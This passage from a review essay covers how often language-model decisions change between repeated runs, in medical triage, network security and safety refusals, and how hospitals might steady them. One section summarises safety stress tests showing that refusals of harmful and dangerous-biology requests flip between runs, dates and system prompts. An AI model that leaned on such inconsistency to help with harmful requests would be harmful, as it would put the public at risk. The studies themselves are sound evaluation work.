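Roberts (2026), in *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, tested 23 models on 20 invented referral letters in July 2026. Each model sorted the letters into five categories, from "Emergency" (within a day) to "Routine" (within 12 months). It received each letter three times with a simple prompt and three times with an advanced one, which included an instruction to reason step by step and lists of conditions for four of the five categories. All 2,760 runs returned a usable category.

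The advanced prompt helped mainly the weaker models. The standard deviation of accuracy across models fell from about 12 percentage points to about 5, and the weaker models also got more referrals right in all three runs. The best models matched the experts on 18 of the 20 referrals. Some models still under-triaged patients with the advanced prompt, which included instructions to make patients wait as long as was safe and to ignore pain.

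Roberts does not report a flip rate, and the published scores can't be converted into one because they combine stability with accuracy. A referral counted as "high-confidence correct" if all three runs matched the experts. But for 8 of the 20 referrals, the experts accepted either of two neighboring categories, so a model that answered "Urgent", "Semi-Urgent" and "Urgent" could get the top score even though its category changed. A model that gave the same wrong category three times and one that gave three different wrong categories both scored a miss. Roberts has published every output, so anyone can calculate the flip rates.

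### Inpatient decisions with no single right answer

In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) chose four decisions on which doctors often differ. One is whether to transfuse a 58-year-old man with heart failure whose hemoglobin has been 7 to 7.5 throughout his hospital stay and is 6.9 today. A common rule is to transfuse below 7, but the extra fluid could make his heart failure worse.

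The researchers put each case to six models five times, in new sessions, in March and April 2025. The prompt asked what the model would do and why, and the researchers reduced each answer to one of two options. They counted "I would definitely" and "I would lean toward" as the same answer when they favored the same option.

| Model | Transfuse? | Restart blood thinner after a bleed? | Discharge despite a lab change? | Give a temporary blood thinner around a procedure? |
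|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-o1 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Grok 3 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| OpenEvidence | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Each entry in the table is the number of runs that gave the model's more common answer. The recommendation changed between runs in 12 of the 24 combinations of model and case, and in 6 of those the runs split three to two. On average, two runs of the same model on the same case disagreed 25% of the time.

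A doctor could defend either choice, so these flips are not necessarily errors. But a doctor who asks only once may mistake the answer for a settled one, and none of the models' answers explicitly described the decisions as uncertain. OpenEvidence, a product trained on medical literature, never changed its recommendation and gave short, confident answers, but that doesn't make its choices less debatable. It was the only model that didn't mention the patient's risk of stroke when asked about restarting the blood thinner.

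All six models are now old, and with five runs a three-to-two split could easily have been four to one. The study is valuable mainly for its cases, which resemble the questions a busy doctor might type into a chatbot. The doctor would see only one of the five answers.

### Two studies from the GPT-4 period

In September 2023, Franc, Hertelendy and colleagues ran a much larger test, published as *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage* (2024). GPT-4 sorted 391 simulated disaster victims using START, a simple protocol that assigns each victim a color: red for immediate treatment, yellow for delayed treatment, green for people who can walk, and black for those not expected to survive. Five doctors wrote a total of nine prompts, and the researchers ran each prompt ten times on every victim, for a total of 35,190 runs. The model had to answer with only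 the color.

All ten runs gave the same triage color in 49.3% of the 3,519 combinations of prompt and victim. Across all nine prompts, 27 of the 391 victims (6.9%) got the same color every time. The second figure reflects both repeatability (agreement between runs of the same prompt) and reproducibility (agreement between prompts). It would have been lower even if the prompts made no difference, because it requires agreement across 90 runs per victim instead of ten.

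To separate variation between runs from variation between prompts, Franc and colleagues used a method from factory quality control that treats the model as a measuring instrument and the prompts as its operators. They attributed 14% of the total variation to repeated runs of one prompt, about 4% to the change of prompt, and most of the rest to real differences between victims. Despite its small share of the variation, the prompt's wording clearly affected which triage color victims got, since accuracy ranged from 46.7% with the worst prompt to 72.0% with the best.

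Of the nine prompts, the one with the most stable results had the second-lowest accuracy, at 54.4%.

Pham, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages*, found much more stable results in a smaller test. They wrote 150 messages from imaginary kidney patients, divided equally into emergency, urgent and non-urgent. ChatGPT-4 sorted the messages twice, two weeks apart, and put 92% of them in the same category both times (kappa 0.88).

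ChatGPT got 140 of the 150 messages right in each round, so its accuracy of 93% doesn't show that about 12 messages changed category or that its errors shifted toward over-triage. It under-triaged six messages and over-triaged four in the first round, then under-triaged one and over-triaged nine in the second. At least three emergencies that it under-triaged in the first round were classified correctly in the second.

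The researchers gave the instructions once and then entered the messages one by one, apparently in the same conversation, so earlier answers could have influenced later ones. The order of the messages also differed between rounds. This reordering and any update to the model during the two weeks may have added to the 8% that changed.

### How often people disagree with each other and with themselves

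Nurses and doctors also give the same patient different triage levels, and studies measure their consistency in two ways. Inter-rater agreement is agreement between people who assess the same case. *Reliability and validity of triage systems in paediatric emergency care* defines intra-rater agreement as agreement when one nurse triages the same case at different times. Repeated runs of a model correspond to intra-rater agreement, but most published figures are for inter-rater agreement.

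The four rheumatologists who set the standard for Roberts first sorted the 20 referrals independently, and their agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.596. Pairs of them chose the same category 68.3% of the time and were within one level of each other 98.3% of the time. All four agreed on only half of the referrals.

*Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components* (Farrohknia, Castrén and colleagues, 2011) reviewed ten studies of emergency triage with kappas from 0.20 to 0.87. Part of this range arises because the highest kappa is weighted, which gives partial credit for near misses, and the lowest is not. The reviewers rated the evidence as limited for one triage scale and insufficient or missing for all the others.

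Later figures for agreement between nurses are near the top of that range. In *Nurses' accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool* (Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues, 2015), 69 nurses in four Swiss hospitals assigned ESI levels to 30 practice cases, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.78. *Are Pediatric Triage Systems Reliable in the Emergency Department?*, a meta-analysis of triage scales for children, gives 0.747.

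Fewer studies have had the same person rate a case twice. In *Triage capabilities of medical trainees in Ghana*, 59 medical students and 43 junior doctors sorted 25 written cases with the South African triage scale. When they rated a case again, they chose the same level 74% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Agreement between trainees was only fair, with an unweighted kappa of 0.28 for the students and 0.29 for the doctors. Because the repeat ratings are reported as percentages and the agreement between trainees as kappas, we can't use them to work out how much of the disagreement between trainees came from each trainee's own inconsistency.

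In *A reliability study of the rapid emergency triage and treatment system*, nurses rated 20 written cases about children in two waves. Differences between the patients accounted for about 82% of the variance in the ratings. Less than 1% came from some nurses being stricter than others overall. The remaining 18% was specific to a nurse and a case. This could be because nurses would have rated the same child differently on another day, or because they had lasting differences of opinion about particular children, and the analysis can't separate the two.

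The lowest figure comes from *Informative triage scales may be superior to non-informative ones*, a commentary on another study. It cites an unweighted kappa of 0.33 between nurses' first and second ratings of the same scenarios, and 0.18 for nursing students. The commentary suggests that the scenarios may have left out important details, which raters filled in differently each time.

The chatbots in the urology study had kappas of 0.76 to 0.96 across their three runs, well above the nurses' 0.33. This gap doesn't show how much steadier the chatbots are, because they sorted different cases into fewer categories, and kappa depends on the mix of categories. On the other hand, human figures for self-agreement may be too high, because a person may remember a case and repeat the earlier answer, which a model in a new conversation can't do. I think current models agree with themselves about as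 well as clinicians do, or better, but none of these studies gave the same cases twice to both models and clinicians.

### Refusals of harmful requests

A model also makes a categorical decision when it either helps with a dangerous request or refuses. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested how stable this decision is by giving 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. The table shows the share of requests whose label changed at least once.

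| Model | Temperature 0, five runs | Temperature 1, five runs | All four temperatures, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

The paper's headline figure, that 18 to 28% of requests flip, comes from the last column. That column includes deliberate temperature changes and four times as many runs, so the first two columns are better estimates of repeatability.

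Some of the flips came from the judge. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 produced exactly the same text in all five runs at temperature 0, but Larsen found that the judge still gave different labels for 9 of them (5.8%). At that rate, the judge alone would produce about 51 flips across all 876 requests, out of the 81 that Larsen counted for that model. For Llama, the judge changed its label on only 1 of 643 requests with identical responses, so nearly all of Llama's flips may reflect real changes in its text.

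The flip rate also depends on how responses are labeled. Averaged over the four models and all 20 runs, it was 24.9% with three labels. It fell to 17.8% when partial help counted as full help, and to 11.4% when partial help counted as a refusal. Replacing triage levels with actions has the same effect.

Labels varied most from run to run on requests where the rule is unclear. The most common label accounted for less than 80% of the runs for 89% of the 112 requests involving copyrighted material, but for none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

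Newer tests use more runs or larger models. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran about 90 safety prompts on four models at temperature 0, first three times and then 100 times. For every model, fewer prompts went without a failure in the 100-run test than in the three-run test. A longer test would show this drop even if the model hadn't changed, because a prompt that fails in 1% of runs fails at least once in about 3% of three-run tests and 63% of 100-run tests. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of AI agents that use tools, reports the same pattern for every model it covers.

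A failure rate doesn't measure how often a model's decision changes between runs, since a prompt that fails in all 100 runs is perfectly stable. The rate also depends heavily on what counts as failure. In Broadwater's test, Gemma 3N failed 4 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B when only harmful answers counted, 11 times as often when other failures to refuse counted too, and 2.5 times as often when gibberish also counted.

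In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) asked 52 models each of 398 questions about dangerous biology ten times. All 52 models refused the same 10 questions in at least seven of the ten runs, but only 4 questions in every run.

The test was repeated on four of the models in July 2026, a few weeks after the first round. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at 95%. Random variation can't explain shifts this large in averages over thousands of runs. Gemini's refusals came from the model's own answers in May, but almost all came from a filter in Google's service in July. Doing more runs in May would not have given an accurate figure for July.

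Changing the system prompt can affect a model's refusal rate as much as testing it on a different date. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tried four versions of the system prompt on 36 questions about biological research. The refusal rates of two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, but those of three models from other companies varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points. Because the prompts differed, this variation is a failure of reproducibility rather than repeatability.

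### Network security alerts

*Assessing the Stability of LLM-Generated Explanations in Network Security via Repeated Sampling* (Turner, Gulum and Kantardžić, 2026) is one of the few studies to measure both a decision and its explanation in the same runs. Four open-weight models were given 360 records of network traffic, 30 times each. The models had to classify the traffic and justify their decision to the person who would act on it.

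Models with good accuracy in a single run could still differ in how consistently they made the same decision. When explanations varied, it was more often because one run on a particular record produced an explanation very unlike the others than because every run differed slightly. One such outlier would barely lower an average similarity score, because if one of 30 explanations is completely different, 28 of every 30 pairs still match.

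The study can't show whether the decisions were less stable than the explanations, because Turner and colleagues measured decisions by entropy and explanations by the distance between embedding vectors. A security team would also want to know whether the outlying explanations came with a different decision. If they didn't, the alert would lead to the same action, but the analyst would check it against the wrong reason.

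### Patterns that recur

Borderline cases change more often than clear ones. The urology study is the best evidence, because the researchers decided which cases were borderline before they ran the models. Across the six chatbots, the category changed in 3 or 4 of the 150 pairs of chatbot and emergency, and in 29 or 30 of the 150 pairs of chatbot and borderline case. But a model's advice can also change on cases that experts consider clear, as Claude's did for at least two patients whom the urologists wanted in the emergency department at once.

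Most changes are between neighboring levels. When GPT-4 assigned more than one color to a disaster victim with the same prompt, the colors were one step apart in 82% of combinations. One step can still be a large change. On the scale Franc and colleagues used, green (a victim who can walk) is next to black (one who is expected to die). Changes of more than one step also occur, as in some of the advice about late-life depression.

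Models differ widely in how stable they are on the same cases, but a model that is stable on one decision may not be stable on another, so a hospital can't choose a stable model from a general ranking. GPT-o1 gave the same answer in every run for three of the four inpatient decisions and split three to two on the fourth. Claude Opus 4.8 was the least stable of the six chatbots in urology, yet its refusal rate was the only one of four that didn't change between May and July.

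### Why the percentages can't be pooled

These results are hard to average into one flip rate for language models, partly because the number of runs varies from 2 to 100 and more runs reveal more flips.

Pairwise disagreement removes that obstacle. It is about 8% for the nephrology messages, roughly 3 to 15% for the six urology chatbots, and 25% for the inpatient decisions. These figures still differ mainly because the researchers chose different kinds of cases. Pham and colleagues wrote messages about clear clinical situations, while Landon and colleagues looked for decisions on which doctors disagree, so an average of the two would reflect the choice of cases more than the models.

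The studies also differ in what changed between runs. The urology runs took place on one day with the same input, the nephrology rounds were two weeks apart with the messages in a new order, and Larsen's pooled figure combines runs at four temperatures. In some studies the model chose a category from a list. In others, a person or a second model assigned the category afterwards, and that step introduced its own errors.

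Even among decisions about seeking or giving urgent care at temperature 0, stability varies widely. Only 0.4% of ESI levels changed in Young and Matthews' noise check, while the most common action of Harada's simulated patients accounted for little more than half of the runs.

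## Making the decision steadier

If a hospital's triage model too often assigns the same case different levels from one run to the next, the hospital can make the server repeat its output exactly, combine several runs, give the model a narrower decision, or pass close cases to a nurse. Most of these methods won't correct a triage level that is wrong in every run.

### Deterministic serving

Batch-invariant routines removed all the variation in the tests by Thinking Machines Lab and Suzuki. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs, now offer these routines as a setting, but using them slows the server because it can no longer switch to the fastest routine for the current load.

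Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang's deterministic mode took 34% longer on average, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's original routines, and recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, found that batch-invariant routines more than doubled response times and cut tokens per second by up to 74%. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, measured 1.67 to 10.3 times the usual time per token, but the highest figures came from servers that received requests faster than they could answer them. Both teams were presenting faster alternatives, so they had a reason to choose demanding tests. Suzuki's Gemma test slowed by only 18%.

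For a single emergency department, the slowdown may not matter much. Triage requests are short and arrive a few at a time, so even a tripled response time might add only a few seconds per patient. A vendor with thousands of simultaneous users would need many more GPUs, which may be why commercial customers usually can't turn the setting on.

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, avoid slowing every request by checking the output after the server has generated it:

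1. The server generates a fixed number of tokens with its ordinary fast routines.
2. It recomputes those tokens in a pass that always has the same size, so the numbers always add up in the same order.
3. If the tokens match, it sends them to the user. If they don't, it keeps the ones before the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the recomputed one, and continues from there.

The check is cheap because the server can process many existing tokens at once, whereas it has to generate new ones one at a time. The tokens usually match. In Gond and colleagues' throughput tests, the server never had to regenerate more than 11% of them. (Kasa and colleagues' method of rerunning only low-margin texts saves work in a similar way.)

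LLM-42's main advantage is that it does extra work only for the requests that need a repeatable answer. With 11 requests in progress, an ordinary SGLang server generated 931 tokens per second. If just one request needed deterministic output, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed all of them and the total fell to 415, compared with 911 for LLM-42. However, the LLM-42 prototype pauses every request while it checks some of them, and it can't reuse its processing of a shared prompt. If a hospital sent the same long instructions with each patient, the prototype would have to process them again every time.

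Newer methods control the conditions under which the fast routines run. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone and then fill every batch to a fixed size with dummy requests. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) fixes the shape of the batch around the requests that need protection. Xin and colleagues fix in advance the values that determine which routine the server picks. Their method added 4 to 17% to the time per token, but settings tuned for one kind of traffic could make another kind four times slower. They also rebuilt LLM-42 on a newer version of SGLang and found that its typical response time was 15 to 20% longer than their own system's, even when only 2% of requests needed repeatable output.

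The number of flips these measures remove depends on how many the server load causes. Xin and colleagues gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature 0 under three different loads. With ordinary serving, the load changed the text on 790 problems for one model and 484 for the other, but the final answer on only 33 and 16. Qi and colleagues found that the shape of the batch changed 2 of 188 function calls, which are instructions from a model to other software.

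### Why a repeated answer can still be arbitrary

These guarantees hold only while the setup stays the same. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee does not cover changes in the hardware, the version of the routines, the number format, or the number of GPUs that share a model. When Xin and colleagues tuned their system separately for light and heavy loads, the same problem could get different text under the two sets of settings.

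Controlling batching may not be enough to make output repeatable. Qi and colleagues repeatedly sent one prompt to an H100 GPU, with no other requests in the batch, and the output varied until they switched off one of the chip maker's attention routines. This is another exception to He's finding that identical conditions give identical results. At the 280th token, one logit had moved from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the top two tokens and changed the rest of the text. That is the smallest change BF16 allows at that magnitude.

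Suppose levels 2 and 3 are that close for the 34-year-old with a heart rate of 102. A deterministic server might return level 2 for her in every run and then, after the hospital replaces its GPUs, level 3 in every run. Her notes and the model would be unchanged, but the new GPUs would round differently, and that rounding determines which level the server repeats.

A fixed seed has the same weakness. SGLang's deterministic mode can repeat a random draw. If the model has a 90% chance of assigning a patient level 2 and a 10% chance of assigning level 3, the patient would get the same level every time, but there is a 10% chance that it would be level 3.

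Deterministic serving also prevents a repeated-run test from revealing close decisions. A hospital should therefore test the model on borderline patients with the setting off, or on a second type of GPU, before relying on a flip rate of zero. The setting is still useful for investigating harm to a patient, because the hospital can rerun the case and get exactly the output the nurse saw, provided it has kept the same setup.

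### Majority vote

A hospital can also run the model five times on each patient and take the action that at least three runs recommend. If each run has a probability p of returning the model's favored action, the vote returns it with probability

P = Σ_{k=3}^{5} C(5, k) p^k (1 − p)^(5 − k)

Here C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of five.

| Favored action in one run | Favored action in a vote of five | Two single runs disagree | Two votes of five disagree |
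|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 59% | 50% | 48% |
| 60% | 68% | 48% | 43% |
| 70% | 84% | 42% | 27% |
| 80% | 94% | 32% | 11% |
| 90% | 99% | 18% | 2% |

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs works well when the model already clearly favors one answer, but does almost nothing for the closest cases. If the model gives an answer in 55% of runs, it would take about 270 runs per vote for that answer to win 95% of the time.

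The formula assumes that the runs for one patient are independent and all have the same p. Separate requests with sampling on should come close to meeting these assumptions, but Harada's pilot suggests that answers within one conversation don't. On a deterministic server with a fixed seed, all five runs are identical, so the vote adds nothing.

p must also be the probability for that patient, not the model's overall accuracy. A model that is right for 80% of patients may be right every time for those patients and wrong every time for the rest. A majority vote over five runs would then leave its accuracy at 80% instead of raising it to 94%.

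If the model favors the wrong action, taking a majority vote across runs makes that action more likely. Suppose a patient needs treatment now, but the model recommends waiting in 80% of runs. She would be treated 20% of the time based on a single run, but only 6% of the time based on a majority vote of five.

The hospital should vote on the action instead of the level. If five runs return levels 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the most common level is 2, even though three of the five runs gave levels at which the patient can wait. Voting on the action also prevents the ties that can occur between levels, because five votes can't split evenly between two actions.

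Voting takes up to five times as much computing. The runs can happen at the same time, in which case the vote takes only as long as the slowest run. If the hospital does them one after another instead, it can stop as soon as three agree, which saves one or two runs for most patients without changing the result.

### Acting on the most urgent run

Under-triage is usually more dangerous than over-triage, so a hospital might run the model three times and act on the most urgent result. Suppose a patient needs emergency care and each run has an 80% chance of recommending it. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one recommends it is 99.2% (1 − 0.2³). But this approach also increases false alarms. If a patient doesn't need emergency care and each run has a 10% chance of recommending it, the chance of a false alarm across three independent runs is 27% (1 − 0.9³).

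Because emergencies are the minority, the extra false alarms far outnumber the extra emergencies caught. Among 1,000 such patients, 50 of them emergencies, acting on a single run would miss 10 emergencies and raise 95 false alarms. Acting on the most urgent of three runs would miss fewer than one emergency and raise about 257 false alarms, or roughly 17 extra false alarms for each extra emergency caught.

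Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the model has the same 80% chance of catching every emergency. If the model always catches the same 40 of the 50 emergencies and always misses the other 10, extra runs won't catch any more. But some misses vary from run to run, including at least two of Claude's three misses in the urology study.

The rule makes decisions steadier for some patients and less steady for others. If the hospital applied it twice to the first patient, the two results would disagree 1.6% of the time, compared with 32% for two single runs. For the patient with the 10% false-alarm rate, disagreement would rise from 18% to 40%.

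If the model reports a probability for each option, a hospital could be about as cautious with one run as with three by treating a patient as urgent whenever the model's probability of an emergency is above 20%. The effect is similar because three runs are more likely than not to produce at least one alarm once the chance per run passes about 21%. Using one run also avoids the added randomness of three draws.

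### Letting written rules set the level

Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, built a telephone triage system in which the model never chooses the level of urgency. It works from a nurse's note of the call and 314 commercial guidelines that nurses already use:

1. The model extracts the patient's age, sex and reason for calling.
2. A similarity search narrows the guidelines to a short list, and the model picks one.
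3. The model answers every yes-or-no question in that guideline, for example whether the patient is vomiting blood. Anything that the note doesn't mention counts as "no".
4. Ordinary software goes through the answers from the most urgent level down and assigns the level of the first "yes". Some questions send the case to another guideline instead, and the process repeats.

The researchers compared this with three simpler uses of the same model, GPT-5.2. In the first, the model received the note and a list of levels with definitions. In the second, it also searched the web. In the third, the researchers pasted the selected guideline into the prompt and let the model choose the level. They ran each version ten times on 50 invented scenarios with five levels of urgency.

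| Version | Scenarios that flipped in ten runs | Average accuracy | Right in all ten runs | Wrong in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLMTS | 6% | 96.6% | 47 of 50 | 0 |
| Guideline pasted in | 12% | 91.8% | 43 of 50 | 1 |
| Plain model | 20% | 65.8% | 28 of 50 | 12 |
| Web search | 26% | 70.6% | 28 of 50 | 9 |

The plain model was right in some runs and wrong in others on 10 scenarios, and these account for its entire flip rate of 20%. On each of the 12 scenarios it always got wrong, it therefore gave the same wrong level in all ten runs, so voting could not have corrected any of those 12. Most of the errors were over-triage.

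Access to the guideline explains most of the gain in accuracy. The evidence is weak that following it question by question also makes the level steadier. The flip rates of 6% and 12% correspond to only 3 and 6 scenarios, and the two versions had nearly the same modal consistency (0.974 and 0.970).

The rule in step 4 is fixed, but the answers it uses can change between runs. If a guideline had 40 questions and each answer had a 0.1% chance of changing, at least one answer would change in about 4% of cases. One mistaken "yes" near the top of the list is enough to send an ambulance. The method helps because questions about facts stated in the note usually have a clear answer, whereas "how urgent is this?" may not.

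The accuracy figures probably overstate how well ALLMTS would do in practice. The publisher of the guidelines also wrote the scenarios, and built each one to test a particular question. On a full set of 566 such scenarios, ALLMTS was right 95% of the time and the plain model 47%. On two sets of cases from other researchers, it was right only 41% and 58% of the time. Clinical experts judged that those cases contained too little detail to settle the level without asking the patient another question. But real notes also leave things out, and ALLMTS treats a symptom nobody asked about as absent. The team is developing a version that can answer "unknown" and then question the caller or hand over to a nurse.

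Fixed rules can also be steady and unsafe, as Heerschap and colleagues' rule-augmented tool was.

For ESI, software could check the vital signs in question D exactly, since comparing a heart rate of 102 with a limit of 100 doesn't require a language model. The handbook lets the nurse decide whether to move up a patient who exceeds a limit, so the hospital would have to write its own rule. For example, a patient with a heart rate between 101 and 110 and other vital signs in range might stay at level 3 until a nurse repeats the measurement. That range is somewhat arbitrary too, but clinicians would have chosen it in advance, and it would apply to every patient in the same way.

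### Decision models

A decision model writes no reasoning, so differences in early wording can't lead two runs to different conclusions. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* tested 13 of these models three times each on 1,273 exam questions. The share of questions with the same answer in all three runs ranged from 92.3% for Solar Decide to 100% for four models. The table shows six of the 13.

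| Decision model | Accuracy, first run | Same answer in three runs | Same four probabilities in three runs | Wrong when its probability was at least 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 89.1% | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Jev | 88.3% | 98.1% | 44.6% | 1.7% |
| Decider V1.1 27B | 87.8% | 100% | 100% | 3.0% |
| Clef | 84.8% | 100% | 100% | 3.4% |
| Clef Flash | 73.7% | 100% | 100% | 9.7% |
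| Solar Decide Flash | 72.9% | 96.5% | 0% | 12.8% |

Clef Flash gave the same answers in every run, but more than a quarter of them were wrong. Solar Decide Flash's four probabilities varied across the three runs on every question, but its answer changed on only 3.5% of questions.

The best general-purpose model, GPT-6.1 Sol, answered 96.9% of the questions correctly, well above any decision model. It took 2.5 seconds per question, compared with 0.33 for Jev, and cost about 33 times as much. The study ran the general-purpose models only once, so it can't show whether decision models are steadier.

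Decision models gave similar results when they judged other models' answers. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, five decision models, including Jev, received the same 50 requests twice, each asking which of two answers was better. Four of the models repeated every verdict. The fifth, d1-ultra, repeated 45 of the 47 that could be compared. Its probabilities always differed between the two runs, by 0.039 on average and 0.111 at most. Another model, pplx-decider, gave the same probabilities both times.

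Repeating the request is a weak test of stability. Kev 4B, a small decision model, gave the same answer in all three runs on 99.8% of the medical questions. But when *To Jev or Not to Jev* swapped the order of the two answers Kev 4B was comparing, 38.6% of its verdicts changed, compared with 8 to 13% for the strongest decision models.

Skipping reasoning lowers accuracy. On the same judging task, Kev-4B with a checklist of questions was right 68.3% of the time. A general-purpose model of the same size was right 84.0% of the time when it could reason first, but it typically took about two minutes per verdict instead of less than a second.

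### Sending close cases to a person

A flip usually means that the model is near a tie, so a hospital can have a nurse make the decision whenever the model's probability falls within a set range, called a review band. A narrow band is enough to catch most flips, since the probabilities for Jev's unstable verdicts on the chemistry answers were all close to 0.5.

The margin certificate gives a starting point for the band's width. If a model's probability has moved by at most 0.111 in repeated runs, as d1-ultra's did, a margin above 0.222 prevents a flip between two options under shifts of that size. The band would then run from about 0.39 to 0.61, or somewhat wider, because a larger test would probably find larger shifts.

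Catching errors takes a wider band, which the hospital has to set using its own labeled cases. It sorts them by the model's probability, tries several cut-offs, and records how many patients a nurse would have to review at each one and how many errors would remain among the rest. It then chooses a cut-off that the staff can manage and checks the result on cases it didn't use to make the choice. The band can be wider on one side than the other. A hospital worried about under-triage might review every "wait" with more than a 10% chance of being urgent, but accept most decisions to treat at once.

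A cut-off chosen for one model won't necessarily work for another. On the medical questions, a cut-off of 0.90 would have sent 31% of Jev's answers to a person, including 134 of its 149 wrong ones. With Solar Decide Flash, the same cut-off would have sent 41% to a person and let through 96 wrong answers.

The task matters just as much. *To Jev or Not to Jev* describes a test in which a decision model judged every case and passed the uncertain ones to a stronger judge, Claude Opus 5.5. On one set of tasks, sending Opus 17% of the cases was enough to match its accuracy of 91.7%. On a harder set, sending it 60% gave 92.3% accuracy, below the 94.4% Opus reached alone.

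The edge of the band is also an action threshold. If the cut-off is 0.90 and the model gives the same answer with a probability of 0.89 in one run and 0.91 in the next, a nurse reviews the case only in the first run. This kind of flip is less serious than one near 0.5, because the answer stays the same and only the review changes. If the probabilities are accurate, an answer at the edge is right about nine times in ten.

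Many services don't report probabilities, and when a model reasons before answering, the probability of its final token can look far too certain. In these cases, the hospital can measure agreement by running the model five times and sending the patient to a nurse unless all five runs choose the same action. This would catch most patients with a 70/30 split but miss more than half of those with a 90/10 split.

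Asking the model how confident it is would avoid the extra runs, but the number it gives is generated text like the rest of the answer, and ChatGPT Health's barely differed between right and wrong answers. Newer models do better on average. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, the gap between the probabilities that four general-purpose models stated and how often they were right averaged 4 to 9 percentage points, compared with 2 for Jev. But a model that states 80% for every patient and is right 80% of the time has no gap, and the nurse still can't tell from its answers which patients to check. Five runs that split three to two show directly that this patient's care depends on which run the hospital uses.

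Measured agreement and a probability band would both miss confident errors, such as those on the 12 scenarios where plain GPT-5.2 gave the same wrong level ten times. Nurses should therefore also review a random sample of the cases that the band lets through, and assign their own level before they see the model's. They will make mistakes too, but they can ask the patient another question or take her pulse again, which gives them information that extra runs of the model can't provide.

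## Deciding whether the output is stable enough to act on

To know how many patients its triage model will delay, a hospital has to count the urgent patients the model sends to wait, whether or not another run would have sent them for immediate treatment. The model's flip rate doesn't provide this count because it only measures how often decisions change between runs.

### From flips to delayed patients

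Suppose 300 patients arrive at an emergency department each day. Of these, 12 (4%) are urgent patients whom the model sends to wait in 10% of runs. It handles everyone else correctly. If the model is run once per patient, the hospital will delay 12 × 0.10 = 1.2 urgent patients a day on average.

Suppose the hospital uses a fixed rule instead. The rule always sends certain kinds of patient to wait, and 1% of arrivals are urgent patients of those kinds, so it delays three urgent patients a day. Repeated runs of the rule would show no flips, while five runs of the model would show a flip for about 5 of the 300 patients. A hospital that chose by flip rate would pick the rule and delay about 660 more urgent patients a year.

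If the model sends urgent patient i to wait with probability q_i, the expected number of delays is the sum of these probabilities:

delays = Σ_i q_i

Two runs have an 18% chance of disagreeing about that patient when q_i is 10%, but no chance when q_i is 0% or 100%. The disagreement rate therefore can't distinguish a patient whom the model never delays from one whom it always delays.

Extra runs can remove many of the unstable errors. A majority vote of five runs would cut the model's delays from 1.2 a day to about 0.1, while the rule would still cause three a day. But staff are more likely to notice the rule's fixed errors than the model's occasional ones, which would look like unrelated accidents. If the rule sent every woman with signs of an ectopic pregnancy to wait, a doctor would probably see the pattern, and the hospital could add an exception.

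### When one kind of error is worse

The hospital also has to count over-triaged patients, who get an immediate bed without needing one. Suppose system A delays 1.2 urgent patients a day and over-triages 30 others, while system B delays 3 and over-triages 10. Choosing A avoids 1.8 delays a day but adds 20 over-triages, so A is better if one delay does more harm than about 11 over-triages (20/1.8).

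Clinicians have to judge that ratio, and it depends on how busy the department is. Giving a patient a bed they don't need does little harm on a quiet night, but when every bed is full it may delay care for someone who is seriously ill. The FDA notes that tools can cause safety problems by escalating too many patients as well as too few, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

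If the model reports accurate probabilities, the ratio also gives the point at which to act. Let r be the harm of one delay divided by the harm of one over-triage, and p the probability that the patient is urgent. Treating at once does less expected harm when p × r is greater than 1 − p, which means when

p > 1 / (1 + r)

If a delay is 11 times as bad as an over-triage (r = 11), the hospital should treat at once when the probability is above about 8%. A cut-off of 20% would imply that a delay is only four times as bad. Using one ratio for all patients is crude, though, because an hour's wait is far more dangerous for someone who is bleeding internally than for most people at level 2.

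### Averages that hide who is affected

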